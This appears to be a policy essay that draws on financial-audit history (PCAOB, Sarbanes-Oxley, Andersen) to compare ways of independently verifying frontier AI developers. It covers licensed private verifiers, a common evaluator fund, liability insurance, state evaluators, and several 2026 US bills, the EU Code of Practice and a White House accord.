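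Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, and an auditor with thin evidence may still have reached the right conclusion, so these figures don't mean that two-fifths of audited accounts are wrong. The rate could also fall because inspectors have become more lenient.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) measured the effect more cleanly by comparing auditors in countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in with auditors elsewhere who also worked for companies listed in the United States. Auditors who could expect an inspection more often issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this is the best evidence that any of the American reforms made auditors more willing to give bad news.

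Inspections work badly if the firm knows in advance what inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges after its staff obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files beforehand. An AI inspector would have to keep its inspection plans secret from the evaluators as well as the developers.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the provision did not become law. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has outlined plans to revamp its inspections and a new quality control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The standard is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*).

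When the PCAOB started work in 2003, it adopted the accounting profession's existing rules until it could write its own. An inspector of AI evaluators would have no comparable standards to apply. AEF-1 covers the conditions of an AI evaluation but doesn't settle how much testing is enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains why better rules will be hard to write: it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to, and people don't agree on the main risks.

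An inspector could still begin with simpler questions: did the evaluator disclose its conflicts of interest, do its records support what it published, and did it accept the developer's word for something it could have checked? EY made this last kind of mistake when it failed to write to Wirecard's bank.

### Licences for private verifiers

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still choose their auditors, but a committee of independent directors makes the choice instead of managers. That is an improvement, though Enron's own independent directors did little to question Andersen.

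Several proposals for AI would still let developers choose who checks them, but only from among licensed firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea "regulatory markets". The government would set safety outcomes, and private verifiers would compete to check whether developers achieve them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed an opt-in version. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it as protecting developers that meet a licensed body's standards from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's approach into model legislation.

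The case for licensing verifiers is that officials understand frontier models less well than the people who build them, and that a testing method fixed by law could be out of date within months. Verifiers who compete have a reason to improve their methods. Fathom adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable in practice. But Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts that only a government can set minimum standards for everyone.

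*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as companies do with their auditors. Competition among verifiers improves their work when the developer wants quality, but a developer in a hurry may want a quick certificate.

Whether the threat of losing a licence would be enough depends on how easily the government can spot a lenient verifier. Suppose it repeats one assessment in five, each repeat has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a softened finding, and a licence is worth $50 million. The expected cost of softening one finding is then:

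0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million = $5 million

That might deter most verifiers. But if the finding is a matter of judgement, a repeat might expose the softening only 5 per cent of the time:

0.2 × 0.05 × $50 million = $0.5 million

A verifier could easily earn more than that by keeping a large developer happy. The government would also need its own experts to repeat the assessments, although the lack of such experts was a reason to use private verifiers. The scheme isn't self-defeating, because the government would need far fewer experts than if it did all the work itself. But a government that issued licences and then checked nothing would recreate the market in which Andersen worked.

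### Assigning evaluators from a common fund

The Gujarat experiment suggests fixing this by having a public body assign the verifier and pay it from a central pool. The PCAOB already gets most of its money in a similar way, from a compulsory levy on listed companies. If six frontier developers each paid $5 million annually, the fund would have $30 million a year, enough for several evaluators to work continuously.

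The US came close to trying this in finance. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage security or similar product, so that banks could no longer shop for a good rating. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never set up the system.

Random assignment works less well when there are few evaluators to choose from. Conflicts of interest would rule out some, and others would lack the right expertise, so the choice might come down to one or two. The fund would also need protection from lobbying, since the companies paying the levy would be asking Congress to lower it, and a law would still have to guarantee evaluators access. Even so, this arrangement addresses the incentive to be lenient most directly, because a developer could not use the fee to reward or punish the evaluator.

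### Assessments backed by an insurer's money

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Suppose a policy pays out $1 billion after a disaster:

If the yearly chance is 1 per cent: 0.01 × $1,000 million = $10 million

If it is really 3 per cent: 0.03 × $1,000 million = $30 million

If an insurer relied on a lenient assessment, it would undercharge by $20 million a year, so it would have good reason to hire a strict evaluator. An auditor has no such direct loss when it is too lenient. LawAI also argues that insurers can value safety more than their customers do. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, while a company that insures the whole street gains most of it.

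Insurance works as oversight only for losses that the insurer would have to pay. If a disaster did $500 billion of damage and the policy paid $1 billion, the insurer would bear only 0.2 per cent of the loss. Insurers can also misjudge the risk of a rare disaster for years before a claim reveals the mistake. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent each year, an insurer has about a 90 per cent chance of collecting ten years of premiums without a claim. AIG insured many of the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, and the American government had to commit about $180 billion to rescue it.

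Insurers don't seem eager to take this on. AIG and several other insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built a system for verifying customers' security. That history counts against LawAI's hope that insurers will investigate if their own money is at risk.

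Two other proposals are meant to make more money available. Trout (2024) wants a compulsory disaster insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power they use. Computing power would be simple to measure, but a fee based only on it would charge careful and careless developers the same. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make developers share liability for each other's catastrophes, which might lead them to insure one another and watch one another closely. They would understand each other's work better than an ordinary insurer could, but they are competitors and might all find it convenient to keep quiet.

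### When the state does the checking

Governments can also do the evaluations themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine other regimes and concluded that public bodies should be directly involved when the risk to the public is high, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. Frontier AI meets all three conditions when an evaluator needs to see inside a model. Stein and colleagues would have private firms, under public oversight, do most of the tests that only put questions to a model and most audits of companies' security and governance.

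This division of labour is sensible, but it needs many staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds, as it does for nuclear safety. Without them, a legally required review can have little effect because the agency may not be able to finish it. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

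State evaluators also need to be open about how they work. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in August that nobody outside the White House's reviews of AI models knew who the evaluators were or whether they were competent. This secrecy lets people suspect favouritism when a model passes and political revenge when it fails. Publishing the evaluators' names and methods would help reduce that suspicion, even if some results have to stay secret.

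### What governments have asked for so far

By early December 2026, governments had tried or proposed almost every arrangement except the common fund and compulsory insurance.

| Instrument | Who would check developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Bill in the US Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with approval required before release | Bill in the US Congress |
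| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft in the US Congress |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five private verifiers that the state approves | Law since spring 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | In use, voluntary |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed, voluntary |

The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have required the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. LawAI counts it among the proposals that would typically let developers choose and pay their verifiers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that it also lacked a requirement for contemporaneous records, which people write when they make a decision rather than afterward. This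 is a good criticism, because such records would help an auditor tell an honest mistake from a lie. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a breach.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe, and a developer could pick the least strict one. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by having the government set the standards and do the testing, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

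None of the three is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

The states have moved a little faster. In Connecticut, a verifier's certificate will help a company defend itself in court but won't protect it completely. California's SB 813 would have given developers more protection, but it failed this session, and Virginia is studying the idea. Connecticut's weaker protection is the safer choice, because courts can still examine cases where the verifier was wrong.

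Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exemption is realistic given the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help end that shortage. Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act.

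The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks most like Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
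- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed

Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it has no inspector and no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Two weeks earlier, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition had asked the Senate to require independent audits against standards set by the government.

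Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to assess a developer and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

In early December the six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due. They don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has reported anything.
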